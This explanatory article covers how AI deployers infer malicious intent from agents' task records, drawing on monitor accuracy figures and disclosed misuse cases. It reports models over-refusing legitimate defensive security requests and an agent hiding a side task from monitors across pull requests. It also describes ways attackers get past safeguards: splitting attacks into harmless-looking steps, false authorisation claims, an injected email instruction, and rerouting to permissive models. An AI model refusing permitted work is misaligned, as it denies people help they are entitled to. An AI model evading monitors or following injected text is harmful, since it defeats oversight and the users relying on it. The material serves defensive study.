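# Inferring malicious user intent from an AI agent's task context

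## What inferring intent means for a deployed agent

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop and uses tools, such as a web browser or a command line, to carry out a task for a user. A deployer is an organisation that makes an agent available, and may be the model's developer or a company building on someone else's model. Some users want help with theft, fraud or sabotage, and deployers try to recognise them from the tasks they give the agent. But a thief and a tester hired by a company could use exactly the same words to ask an agent to find the weaknesses in the company's login system and show which of them would let someone in. The agent would take the same steps for either user: work out what software the login page runs on, try known flaws, try some passwords, and write up whatever worked.

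Anthropic discusses this kind of dual-use task, one whose steps can serve either legitimate or harmful purposes, in its account of the safeguards on Claude Fable 5. In penetration testing, for example, someone imitates an attack on a system to find its weaknesses. Anthropic says context separates the honest case from the harmful one: "who is doing the work, and under what authorization?" The user may not give either answer in the instruction, whether they are a tester with a contract or a thief, so the deployer has to infer the user's intent, the purpose for which they want the task done, from whatever else it can see.

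### Who sees which part of a task

The task context a deployer can see includes the user's instructions, any files that came with them, the agent's tool calls (the commands it issues to other software), its outputs, and the history and identity behind the account. For the login task, the files might include a letter listing the systems the tester may access, and the tool calls would show which addresses the agent contacted. The account's history might include six months of similar reports for other clients, or the account might have been created that morning.

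Few deployers have all of this information at once. In *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) divide the operation of an LLM-enabled application into eight stages, from the user's first prompt through choosing and running tools to the final reply, and argue for security logs across them. Their list of fourteen threats includes misuse, such as "high-risk user intents" and repeated attempts to get around refusals. But when one company runs the application and another runs the model, each holds only its own part of the logs.

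The model's developer processes the prompts and outputs, including the commands the model writes for its tools. The developer may also have the model's chain of thought, the working notes it produces before it acts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a monitor that reviews these notes alongside the agent's actions. But the developer may know almost nothing about the user if another company's product stands between them. OpenAI recommends, but does not require, that such companies attach a "safety identifier" to each request. This is a stable code for the end user, which the company can make by hashing an email address, so that OpenAI can tell users apart without learning their names. If a company omits these codes, one user's suspicious security work can cause the whole organisation to lose access temporarily, according to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*. The developer may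 also lack the full sequence of events. Some requests through OpenAI's API carry no lasting conversation identifier, so its monitor for agents that stray from their instructions cannot join those requests into a complete run.

The company building on the model knows more about the user's account and payments, and about what the product is for. It also controls the tools, and OpenAI tells companies whose agents can take sensitive security actions to compare each proposed tool call with the approved scope before it runs. A security firm can apply for trusted access, which gives wider permissions to users whose identity and line of work OpenAI has reviewed. But that approval does not set the scope of any particular job, so it doesn't show whether the tester is allowed to test this login page.

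The enterprise customer, whose own staff use the agent, is the most likely of the three to have the contract or to know whom to call about it. How much of that customer's traffic the developer may keep is now disputed. Under zero data retention, the provider discards prompts and outputs once it has processed a request. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* ended that arrangement for most organisations using its most capable models and set a 30-day retention period. By default no employee can read the stored text, though a small group of approved reviewers can open it when, for example, an automated system flags it. Anthropic said in a risk report, quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), that it expected customers to dislike the rule. But it held that attacks spread over several requests would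 otherwise escape detection.

Both companies have since designed ways for the customer to keep the data. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes automated systems that look for patterns across related requests. The customer receives the full alert, and OpenAI receives only its category and severity. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system in which activity data stays in the customer's cloud account, while Anthropic runs the detection and sends the flags to the customer's staff. Both designs give the details to the customer, who is best placed to know whether anyone hired a tester. Both designs also depend on the customer being honest, which is a fair assumption for a bank monitoring its employees but a weaker one for a small firm that a criminal has set up to buy access.

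Verified identity is evidence from outside the task. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* relaxes the safeguards for security professionals. Individual applicants show a government photo ID, and organisations add a legal name, address and registration number. A company's in-house red team must also confirm that someone with authority over the systems authorises each test in advance. These checks are stronger evidence than anything a user can type into a prompt. However, the red team confirms only its general practice when it applies, so this step doesn't give Anthropic the permission for any particular test.

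### Four questions about one task

Discussions of misuse tend to conflate four questions: whether the action is harmful, whether the system's owner has authorised it, whether the user means harm, and whether the agent is still doing what its user asked. For the thief at the login page, the first three answers all indicate misuse, which is perhaps why people merge the questions, but small changes to the case can make the answers differ.

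An employee who probes her employer's login page out of curiosity, without asking anyone, lacks authorisation but means no harm. A contractor may have signed permission for a test but plan to sell the passwords he finds. An honest tester with every permission can still cause real harm by having the agent guess passwords so fast that it locks out thousands of customers.

OpenAI's Cyber Abuse Policy, which binds users of its trusted-access scheme, treats intent and authorisation separately. It forbids dual-use security work if the intent is malicious, if the work lacks proper authorisation, or if it goes beyond the authorisation given. A deployer that can establish that permission is missing therefore does not have to judge motive. This is often easier, because someone can check whether permission was given.

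Checking authorisation requires more than the user's word. *AgentSafeEvo* (2026), a project on training agents against adversaries, catalogues attacks in which users apply social pressure to get unsafe tool use, including false authorisation, urgency and claims of exception. Both a tester and a thief have reason to write "I have permission to test this system". A stated malicious purpose would be far more informative, and Anthropic's verification programme bars any request that includes one at every level of access, but a thief has little reason to state it.

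An agent can stop doing what its user asked even when the user is blameless, so this is a separate question from whether the user is malicious. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in a document or web page that the agent will later read. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) gives an example in which a user asks who else is coming to a networking event. The event's description contains a planted instruction to email an address that the attacker controls, and the undefended agent tries to send the email. Agents can also depart from the user's intent without an attacker. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) examines unsafe actions of this kind that arise from ordinary instructions and surroundings.

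OpenAI's safeguards for GPT-6 Astra follow this division. According to the system card, serious harm from hacking could come from a malicious person using the model or from the model itself taking an unauthorised action. OpenAI runs a different monitor for each of these risks. Monitors are automated systems, separate from the agent, that read its activity and score or flag it. The misalignment monitor looks for an agent that has gone outside its user's instructions, for instance by deleting things without being asked. The misuse monitor sorts content by topic and then by its place in a list of threats, and blocks content in the high-risk part of the list. This mostly tests whether the content is harmful. OpenAI considers motive later, at the account level, where it may act against dual-use work if it sees signs of malicious intent or a pattern of escalation.

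### Tools that check a different "intent"

In the research literature, many tools labelled with the word "intent" check whether an agent is sticking to its user's request. In *Least-Privilege Auditing*, a language model turns the request into an "intent graph", a plan of permitted steps, before the agent has read any outside material. Ordinary code then compares the agent's calls with the plan, letting through those that only read the user's own data. For the networking question, the audit blocked an email because sending one was not in the plan. *AgentTracer* (2026) has a similar module for "user intent alignment", which builds an "authorization space" from the request and looks for tool calls that drift outside it. Authorisation here means whatever the user asked for, regardless of whether the owner of the target system has agreed to it.

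These defences are sensible against hijacking but useless for catching the thief, because they take the user's request as the standard of correct behaviour. An agent that breaks into the login system exactly as the thief asked will pass. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (Copty, Haiby and colleagues, 2026) finds that three well-known monitors, AlignmentCheck, Task Shield and MELON, rely on the current request in the same way.

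Copty and colleagues at Microsoft propose using the purpose for which an organisation deployed the agent, as set out in its policies and configuration, as the reference point rather than the request. They test the user's objective against that purpose, since it may be legitimate, mistaken, out of scope or malicious. This helps a good deal with scope. On 887 test interactions across 35 invented agents, a classifier given only the raw configuration had an F1 score of 8% at identifying harmless but out-of-scope requests, compared with 76% when it had a profile of the agent's purpose. (F1 falls with both misses and wrong flags.) A travel-booking agent with such a profile would have good grounds to refuse the login request, whoever sent it. An agent that a company deployed for security testing would not, because Copty and colleagues reserve the label "malicious" for interactions with an explicit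 attack objective, and the thief has written what a tester would write. Inferring malicious intent means determining whether the user means harm in just the cases where the request fits the agent's job and the agent does as it is told.

### Measuring whether a monitor is right

Four measures describe how well a monitor separates malicious cases from legitimate ones. The figures below are invented, for 1,000 tasks.

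| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Malicious | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Legitimate | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of all cases that are malicious, here 100 in 1,000, or 10%. Recall is the share of malicious cases the monitor flags, 80 of 100, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of legitimate cases it flags, 45 of 900, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are malicious, 80 of 125, or 64%. A reviewer who opens an alert cares most about precision, which drops as malicious cases become rarer, even if recall and the false-positive rate stay the same.

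The arithmetic depends on what the rows mean. Fable 5's classifiers are meant to block penetration testing as a category until Anthropic has better ways of limiting it to known good users. A classifier that stops the hired tester has therefore worked as designed, because it is meant to detect a type of activity. The same block would be a false positive for a monitor meant to detect malicious intent. This makes a published recall figure hard to interpret without knowing which of the four questions the labellers were answering.

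How accurate a monitor looks also depends on what counts as one case. In a split task, a user divides a harmful goal into requests that each look harmless. Research papers call this decomposition. The thief might ask in one session what software the login page runs, in another for a summary of that software's known flaws, and in a third, from a different account, for a script that tries a list of passwords. If each request is a case, all three might be in the "legitimate" row, and a monitor that passed them would look accurate.

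### Why insider threats are the closest precedent

A thief who uses an agent has an account, may well have paid for it, and uses only the tools that the deployer supplied. Much of computer security is a poor model for this case because it concerns keeping out people who have no right to access a system. Organisations have already faced this problem with their own staff. *Defining Insider Threats*, from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, defines the threat as an insider's use of "authorized access, wittingly or unwittingly, to do harm". The *insider threat* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, also relies on authorised access. A clerk who copies the customer database before leaving for a competitor opens the same files, with the same password, as a clerk preparing the monthly report. Finding the dishonest clerk therefore requires looking for a bad purpose behind permitted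 actions.

CISA's definition includes the word "unwittingly", so it covers more than malice, and practitioners have trouble telling the cases apart. Rex Booth, the security chief of the identity company SailPoint, says in SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* that when someone uses legitimate credentials, it is very hard to tell malicious intent from a simple mistake or a compromised account. Deployers face compromised accounts too. Some of the misuse that Anthropic has seen involved credentials stolen from enterprise customers, in which case the account's good history belongs to somebody other than its current user. The comparison to insider threats applies almost literally to an enterprise whose own employees use agents. Anthropic found that such customers had long monitored for insider risk and wanted help extending that work to agents.

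In other respects the insider-threat comparison fits less well, mostly to the deployer's disadvantage. An employer knows its staff. CISA updated its insider-threat guide in September 2026, and Infosecurity Magazine reports that the guide is meant to help employees understand behavioural signs of risk. A colleague could notice many of these signs, but a deployer reading prompts could not. An insider, on CISA's definition, harms the organisation that granted the access, so the employer can usually check its own records to see what the employee was allowed to do. The thief's target is a third party, and permission to attack the login page can come only from the company that owns it, not from the deployer that gave the thief access to the agent.

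## What a task's record reveals about its purpose

A task's record is evidence of intent only to the extent that malicious and legitimate users produce different records. Suppose every thief trying to break into a login page writes what a hired tester would write, from the same kind of account, and the agent takes the same steps for both. If the deployer already knows that one in ten of these users is a thief, then after reading the full record, the chance that a given user is a thief is still one in ten.

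### The likelihood-ratio limit

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, covers the general case. In terms of odds:

odds of malice after reading the record = odds before reading it × likelihood ratio

likelihood ratio = P(record | malicious user) ÷ P(record | legitimate user)

The odds that a user is malicious, before reading the task's record, come from the base rate. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the record is if the user is malicious than if the user is legitimate. A ratio above 1 raises the probability of malice, a ratio below 1 lowers it, and a ratio of 1 leaves it unchanged.

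A monitor's flag also has a likelihood ratio, equal to the monitor's recall divided by its false-positive rate. The ratio is 16 for the invented monitor in the earlier table, so a flag raises the odds from 1:9 to 16:9. Those odds equal a probability of 64%, which is the monitor's precision in that table.

A better classifier can extract more of the information in a record, but it can't supply information the record lacks. If thieves and testers produce the same records equally often, any rule that flags 80% of the thieves also flags 80% of the testers. Among 100 thieves and 900 testers, the rule would flag 80 thieves and 720 testers, so 10% of the flagged users would be thieves, the same proportion as in the whole group.

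In practice, the records probably partly overlap. If 60 of the 100 thieves do something no tester would do and the other 40 imitate testers perfectly, an ideal classifier can catch the 60 with no false alarms. To catch half of the other 40, it would also have to flag half of the testers, and its precision would fall from 100% to 15%.

*LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (2026) proves a similar limit for a different problem. Long-running agents replace their earlier conversation with a summary. If an attacker's text survives in that summary, a program that checks permissions can mistake it for the user's own request. The paper shows that a checker that sees only the text can distinguish a forged record from a genuine one only to the extent that their wording differs. Better summaries and better detectors don't help. The proposed fix relies on where the words came from. If the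 user has named a payee, only the user's own words can change it. A deployer trying to infer intent is in much the same position, and may learn more from another source of evidence than from closer analysis of the same prompts.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes two cases that show the same limit in practice. In both, researchers used Claude, Anthropic's model, to work on venoms and toxins that could become painkillers or poisons. The company's biology classifier let most of this work through because it was built to keep novices away from known weapons. Anthropic concluded that it is "not possible to reliably identify the intent of the user" in such technical fields, and that a classifier therefore can't allow the benefits while preventing the harm.

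Sometimes the user doesn't know the task's purpose either. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers. Most of them thought they were doing basic or defensive science, so even a monitor that inferred their intent perfectly would have found it honest.

### Signals of intent, from weakest to strongest

Neither Anthropic's misuse reports nor OpenAI's system cards give measured likelihood ratios for individual signals. Any ranking must rely on how hard each signal is to fake and on what happened in known cases, so the order here is rough.

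A user's claim to have an honest purpose is the weakest signal, because anyone can make it in one sentence. In the campaign described in Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and were doing defensive testing. Asking further questions inside the conversation adds little. In an exchange described in *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer* (2026), a user claims to be the model's developer, and the model correctly replies that it can't check. The user then asks it to devise a test. The model writes the questions, decides what counts as a good answer, grades the replies and declares the user "Verified", all without any evidence from outside the conversation.

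Some models are more likely to refuse a request when the user claims to have permission. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) studied 2,390 legitimate requests from a US college competition in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. Three models from 2024 refused 21.8% of the requests that mentioned authorisation (for instance "I'm on the blue team") and 11.6% of the others. When the researchers reworded the first group to remove the mention, the refusal rate fell to 13.7%. They suggest that the models may have learned to associate such claims with people trying to trick them.

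That reaction could be statistically sound if attackers claim permission more often than defenders do, but the data contain no attackers, so this can't be checked. Defenders' requests that mentioned authorisation and also used words such as "exploit" or "payload" were refused 50% of the time.

A stated bad purpose is strong evidence of malice, but its absence is only weak evidence against it. If one thief in twenty admits the plan and no tester ever does, the lack of an admission lowers the odds of malice by only 5%. Anthropic adds that openly malicious users are often unsophisticated.

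An agent's record can reveal a user's purpose because the agent also handles documents meant for other readers. A Russia-based procurement manager used Claude to write to foreign suppliers on behalf of an unnamed research organisation, and claimed that some magnetometers were for civilian biomedical work. The same user had Claude write briefings to a director that described the purchases as a way around European trade controls. Anthropic notes that the individual requests, such as price quotes and supplier searches, seemed mundane. The briefings were much harder to explain innocently. To keep them out of the record, the manager would have had to write them without Claude, which is a real inconvenience for someone using an agent for administrative work.

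An agent's targets are better evidence of intent than the stated purpose, because a deployer can compare the addresses the agent contacts with the systems a client owns. The range of targets also matters. Chinese-speaking operators in Anthropic's September report targeted roughly fifty organisations, including retailers, healthcare organisations and several governments. A large testing firm might have fifty clients, but one small group would be unlikely to have contracts with all of these.

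Criminals can, however, keep the same kinds of records as legitimate testers. A Russian-speaking extortionist in the same report kept a scope file for each target, and his agents merged their findings into a running report, much as a tester's agents would. Genuine permission can also mislead. Companies pay bug bounties to outsiders who report flaws, and one attacker, whom Anthropic links to the ShinyHunters extortion group, claimed to have collected bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that he also broke into and extorted.

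The sequence of steps is harder to disguise than the target list because an attack has to go through certain stages to work, but a realistic test has to go through them too. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity and gave each a risk score out of 100. The 54 accounts that used Claude for lateral movement, which means moving from one compromised machine to others on the same network, averaged 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group. Technical skill and the number of techniques used were only weakly correlated with the rest of the score (0.28 and 0.27, respectively).

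These comparisons are all between banned accounts. They help identify the more dangerous offenders, but they don't show that lateral movement distinguishes offenders from honest red teams, which clients hire to do the same thing. The sequence is stronger evidence of malicious intent when it continues past the point where a test would stop.

What the user does with the data is usually the clearest sign that a task is theft rather than security testing. A tester needs enough data, perhaps a few rows, to prove that the customer records can be reached, and then tells the owner. The espionage operators had Claude download whole sets of account data, create a permanent hidden account for later access, and sort the stolen data by intelligence value. A French-speaking hacktivist in the September report loaded tens of millions of rows of leaked and stolen data into a search engine he had built, then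 published the search engine on the dark web so that anyone could look up people connected with a political movement by name. It is difficult to think of an honest reason for doing that. But this evidence appears after the theft, so a deployer that waits for it will rarely misjudge a user but will prevent little of the harm.

Hiding activity from the deployer is valuable evidence of malicious intent. Evading the target's defences is much weaker evidence, because testing those defences is part of legitimate security work, and OpenAI lists such testing among the uses its trusted-access scheme supports. Guru and colleagues found such evasion in 84.4% of the accounts they studied, at about the same rate among the highest-risk and lowest-risk users.

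An Iranian malware developer described in Anthropic's report hid his purpose from the deployer by breaking his work into ordinary-looking web-development tasks across smaller sessions. Claude refused nine in ten of his openly malicious requests, but its safeguards performed less consistently when he split the work up this way. A tester with a contract has less reason to disguise the work, though one who is tired of refusals might.

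Some people hide from a deployer for reasons that have nothing to do with the task. Anthropic does not offer Claude in certain countries, and users there disguise their location to use it. One researcher working on bird flu connected through US servers and registered with a privacy-focused email service under an automatically generated username. Anthropic banned the account but says it is not asserting that the scientists in its biology cases intended harm.

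Signals like these also tend to occur together. If several signals were independent within each group of users, a deployer could multiply their likelihood ratios, and five signals with a ratio of 3 each would give a combined ratio of 243. But a hidden location, a private email and a random username probably come from one habit, so multiplying their ratios would count the same evidence three times.

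Infrastructure shared with known offenders can be the strongest signal if nobody else uses it. Anthropic tied about 70 supposedly independent news sites to a single account because they all ran behind one deployment on the same hosting, which unrelated local newspapers would not plausibly do.

A shared connection is much weaker evidence when innocent people also use it. Anthropic found that an account used to draft a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, was connecting through proxies that Anthropic had already linked to a banned group of accounts. The account was a relay that resold access to more than a dozen unrelated customers, so the link was good evidence against the reseller but not against whoever wrote the application. Stolen access can even point to the wrong person. The hacktivist's traffic, for example, was mixed with that of the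 companies whose access keys he had stolen.

### Classifying conduct instead of motive

Deployers often can't tell what a user intends, so they frequently write rules about what the user does. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (February 2026) divides the most important security work into three classes. The examples from the login task are illustrative.

| Class | What it covers | Example from the login task |
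|---|---|---|
| Low-risk dual use | Legitimate or educational work that could plausibly help an attacker | Explaining how a site should limit password attempts |
| High-risk dual use | Complex exploitation, vulnerability research by agents, large-scale scanning, or attack frameworks aimed at hardened systems, without theft or damage | Having an agent hunt for unknown flaws in a well-defended login system |
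| Harmful actions | Unauthorised, destructive or harmful acts on other people's systems, such as stealing credentials or data | Taking the passwords of another company's customers |

OpenAI trained the model to comply fully with low-risk dual-use requests, to answer high-risk ones as helpfully as it can without the risky detail, and to refuse or tone down help with harmful actions. A security tester and a thief who ask it to look for the same flaws get the same treatment, because neither dual-use definition includes the requester's purpose. The definition of harmful actions does include authorisation, so a deployer still needs to know who owns the system.

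OpenAI leaves the harder question of motive until it decides whether to warn, restrict or ban an account, when there is more evidence and a person may review it.

OpenAI acknowledges that dividing requests by conduct has weaknesses. Experts can disagree about which class a request belongs in, and a user who breaks an attack into enough small steps might get useful help with it entirely from low-risk answers.

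The more capable GPT-6 Astra kept the same general approach. The version for general release will review code for security flaws and fix them, but refuses to write working proof-of-concept exploits, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). OpenAI planned to give the advanced security functions to a group of testers first, then extend them to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. The general version therefore refuses exploit requests from honest testers outside the programme as well as from attackers. OpenAI has also trained Astra so that it can refuse a broader range of dual-use requests from users flagged as potentially high risk.

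Guru and colleagues at Anthropic designed their risk score to handle cases where malicious intent is missing. It adds together the threat posed by the user, the model's contribution and the actual or possible impact. Multiplying such factors, which is the more usual method, makes the whole score zero if any one of them is zero. They give the example of a beginner who accidentally produces a working, self-spreading exploit while experimenting with a coding agent. The beginner means no harm, but Anthropic would still want to know about the exploit.

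### How disclosed offenders gave themselves away

The 2025 espionage campaign is a good test of these signals because its operators had anticipated most of them. Their software broke each attack into small technical jobs, such as scanning a system or checking whether a password worked, and passed them to separate copies of Claude. Anthropic says each job looked legitimate on its own. Most of the tools were standard open-source ones that any security tester might use. Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, at times making several requests per second. A person stepped in for a few minutes to approve an intrusion or choose which data to take.

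Anthropic says that "the sustained nature of the attack triggered detection". This suggests that the accumulated pattern mattered more than any one request, but Anthropic doesn't say which signal triggered detection or how long the operators had been active. It detected the operation in mid-September 2025 and spent the next ten days mapping it and banning accounts as it found them. The group had targeted about 30 organisations and broken into a handful. Anthropic also found evidence that the group had handed its access to other teams, which banning the accounts would not undo.

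An explicit admission is very strong evidence of malicious intent, but it helps only if a monitor or a person notices it. A man running a fake-news operation in Bangladesh by himself used a program called "fake_news_3.py" to have Claude write invented stories for rural viewers, and he wrote in his own communications that no one knew the news was fake. By the time Anthropic discovered the operation, he had used 29 accounts and produced at least 1,500 headlines and 300 false stories. Anthropic credits its internal investigations with the discovery but doesn't say whether the file name played any part or how long the operation had run.

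The operators of a network of more than 20 dating apps left far less evidence of their purpose. Over two weeks in April 2026, Claude played more than 4,700 invented people in conversations with at least 25,000 real ones. The instructions looked like those of an ordinary role-play or companionship app. Anthropic says that neither the deception nor the way the apps made money was visible within any exchange, because the fraud lay in advertising the service as fully human. It doesn't say how it found the network. Most of the accounts came through Chinese proxy services, and Anthropic says it often catches such accounts through its general enforcement against account abuse. If that happened here, the content of the conversations may have mattered very little.

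Anthropic gives more detail about a request that it caught early. In May 2026, its biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered the chikungunya virus, which causes fever and severe pain, in ways that affected how it spreads and evades immunity. The application described civilian researchers, but the work was to take place at a military institute, and the combination led Anthropic to investigate. The classifier had blocked all the exchanges associated with the application, but the software platform behind the request was back within days, and its developer soon changed it to send sensitive biology questions to more permissive models. Anthropic identified a dangerous kind of research with a worrying affiliation, but it makes no claim about whether the scientists meant harm.

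Some of the most useful evidence came from outside Anthropic. The September report traces one of its nine influence operations to a tip from investigators who study the Wagner Group, the Russian mercenary organisation, and another to a tip from OpenAI. In the Wagner case, a man was producing material for a radio station in the Central African Republic, and most of it looked like the work of an ordinary local journalist. By the time Anthropic banned him, the station was broadcasting his material daily. Anthropic says it found the other seven operations through its own detections or investigations, but mostly does not name the signal. For most of the hacking cases, it does not even say how it found the user.

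The study of 832 banned accounts, which covers March 2025 to March 2026, is much larger but contains no case histories of this kind. Guru and colleagues say that automated safeguards and human investigators found the accounts, but they don't say what led to each detection or how much the user had done by then. They report that 560 of the users (67%) used Claude to develop malware, typically in preparation for an attack, while only 6.5% used it for lateral movement.

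### What published cases leave out

Judging how suspicious malware development is requires a likelihood ratio: the share of malicious users who develop malware divided by the share of legitimate users who do. The 67% is an estimate of the first share, and it is probably too high, because writing malware is one of the things for which Anthropic bans people. The study includes no legitimate users, so it provides no estimate of the second. If one ordinary programmer in 1,000 develops malware, the ratio is 670. Professional red teams write malware to test their clients' defences, and if one in five of their accounts does so, the ratio among security professionals is just over 3.

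Published cases have the same gap on a larger scale, because they include only the misuse that the deployer caught. They show that detection happens, sometimes against capable opponents, but not how often it fails. Suppose that a deployer bans 800 malicious accounts in a year. Its recall was 80% if there were 1,000 such accounts in total and 8% if there were 10,000, and its published cases could be the same either way. The false-positive rate can't be calculated either without a count of the legitimate users whom the monitors flagged, which neither Anthropic's September report nor the study of banned accounts provides.

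Deployers also choose which caught cases to publish. Anthropic describes the cases in its September report as the most notable and novel it has found, and says they "aren't typical misuse". Guru and colleagues studied only those accounts banned by Anthropic that had enough detail to classify the user's techniques. Both choices are reasonable for studying how attackers work, but they favour users who left a lot of evidence. This matters when judging how well a record reveals intent, because a careful thief who wrote what a tester would write is likely to be missing.

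Changes over time are hard to interpret for the same reason. The share of accounts with a medium or higher risk score rose from 33% in the first half of the study to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues think users were doing riskier things, but acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise.

An account can be linked to a malicious operation without having been used for anything malicious. Anthropic connected nine accounts to a group of Russian freelancers who were building software for a swarm of armed drones. Eight of the nine had done only ordinary freelance work. If a study counted by account and labelled all nine malicious, a classifier trained on those labels would learn to treat ordinary programming as a sign of weapons development.

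Anthropic describes one search that seems to have started from who the users were rather than what they had asked for. The search covered 30 days of activity associated with what Anthropic calls adversarial state institutions, and found roughly 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some had notable potential for harm as well as good, though Anthropic doesn't say how many.

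## How automated monitors judge an agent's run

A deployer with millions of users can't pay people to read every task, so software reviews them first. Most tasks have nothing to do with security, and running a large reasoning model on all of them would be slow and expensive, so developers often build monitors in stages. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), classifiers that need little compute screen all the traffic and pass only suspicious exchanges to classifiers that need more. OpenAI uses a similar design and has published some figures on its accuracy.

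### OpenAI's two-tier monitor

The first tier of OpenAI's agent monitor is a fast classifier that checks whether content is about cybersecurity, without trying to separate attack from defence. If a thief asks an agent to find the weaknesses in a company's login system, the classifier should pass the request to the second tier. It should also pass on a hired tester's request or a student's question about storing passwords, but not a request for a recipe.

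For GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI set this classifier's threshold so that it would pick out at least 90% of the security-related content, whoever wrote it, in a sample that resembled OpenAI's ordinary traffic. An attack that the classifier doesn't recognize as security-related never reaches the second tier.

The second tier is a language model that OpenAI trained to reason about its safety policy. It classifies the content using OpenAI's list of threats, which includes the low-risk, high-risk and harmful classes described earlier, and this determines whether the user can see the response. If the thief's agent starts looking for unknown flaws, the content should fall into the high-risk class. OpenAI may then block it or answer with a less capable model. The flag also counts towards the account's record and triggers a closer analysis of the session, which a person does in some high-risk cases.

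With GPT-5.6, released in 2026, OpenAI added classifiers that read the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while producing text. If the activation pattern suggests that harmful content is coming, the system pauses output to the user while a separate check reviews the content. The system then either blocks the content or resumes sending it. OpenAI has to train new classifiers for each model because activation patterns differ between models. OpenAI also uses activations in the first tier, alongside the older topic classifier, and content flagged by either goes to the second tier. GPT-6 Astra uses the same design.

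OpenAI tested the second tier on GPT-5.3-Codex using deliberately difficult examples. Some were jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards) that an earlier version of the monitor had missed. Others were on the border between high-risk and low-risk dual use. Security experts labelled every example by hand. The GPT-5.6 figures come from a different set of hard cases and measure both tiers together.

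| Monitor | What it judged | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.3-Codex, topic classifier | Prompts and responses | above 90% | not given |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, reasoning monitor | User prompts | 77.8% | 37.1% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, reasoning monitor | Agent's responses | 88.8% | 24.1% |
| GPT-5.6, both tiers | User prompts | 74.9% | not given |
| GPT-5.6, both tiers | Agent's responses | 79.8% | not given |
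| GPT-5.6, both tiers | Overall | 80.6% | not given |

For every 100 prompts that the experts considered high-risk or harmful, the GPT-5.3-Codex monitor flagged 78, plus about 132 others that the experts considered acceptable. For every 100 such responses, it flagged 89, plus about 280 acceptable ones. OpenAI chose this balance to catch as many dangerous exchanges as possible, and accepts that the monitor will sometimes block low-risk work. Precision could be very different in ordinary traffic, where high-risk content is much rarer.

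The experts labelled content according to OpenAI's policy, not the user's motive. Flagging a hired tester whose agent looks for unknown flaws therefore counts as correct, so a monitor with 100% precision could still stop many honest people.

The GPT-5.6 test drew on synthetic examples, borderline cases from real traffic, and conversations that OpenAI's investigators wanted the system to catch, so its lower recall doesn't show that the monitor got worse. If "overall" counts a case as caught when the monitor flags either the prompt or the response, and the two checks failed independently, overall recall would be about 95%. The actual figure is 80.6%, barely above the recall for responses alone, which suggests that the two checks mostly miss the same cases, perhaps because a harmless-looking request tends to get a harmless-looking answer.

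The same system did better on biology, with an overall recall of 94.8%. OpenAI describes the reasoning monitors for both GPT-5.6 and Astra as comparable to GPT-5.5's. It has therefore reported no marked improvement in these monitors while its models became much better at hacking.

A monitor with a recall of about 80% on each response may still miss a serious attack, even though such an attack takes many responses. Misses are unlikely to be independent, because a disguise that works once will often work again. A well-split task may also contain no high-risk responses for the monitor to catch. If misses were independent, ten high-risk responses in a row would get through only about once in ten million attempts. OpenAI makes a related argument that useful help with hacking takes dozens to hundreds of turns, so an attacker who needs a new jailbreak for each turn will soon find it too much work.

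### One message or the whole run

OpenAI concluded from its threat modelling that serious hacking is best assessed as a campaign rather than as separate actions. The second tier, however, classifies individual responses. This makes the decision quick and lets the deployer block the text before the user receives it. But the monitor may treat a list of known flaws in some login software as ordinary reference material, even if the agent identified that software on a stranger's website ten minutes earlier.

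Some newer monitors evaluate more of the conversation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* evaluates each response in the context of the full conversation, because users could exploit the previous generation, which judged outputs in isolation. OpenAI has also given its monitors more context for Astra accounts it considers high-risk.

Showing a monitor more text can make it perform worse, though. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) describes two findings from research on agents that misbehave on their own. Arike and colleagues found that monitors often do better when they see less of a run. They proposed a method in which one model pulls out relevant quotations and another scores only those. Hills and colleagues studied an agent that spread a hidden side task over several pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program's code. Monitors that merely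 saw more of the history failed to catch it. The only monitor that caught it kept a memory of how suspicion was building up.

A monitor with history but no memory rereads the whole transcript at each step and produces a new judgement, while a monitor with memory carries its earlier judgements forward. In the thief's case, a monitor with memory might record that the agent had identified the login software, then that it had collected the software's flaws, and then check whether a script for trying passwords completes the steps of an attack. To support this, a deployer has to store information about each run between steps and decide when to discard old suspicions, because a long and varied session of honest work could otherwise accumulate enough of them to trigger a flag.

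### The user's words, the agent's actions and its reasoning

A monitor can score what the conversation is about or what the agent is doing. The choice matters when the user describes the task misleadingly. For example, a thief can call a break-in a quarterly security review, but his agent still has to contact the target and try the passwords, just as a legitimate tester's agent would.

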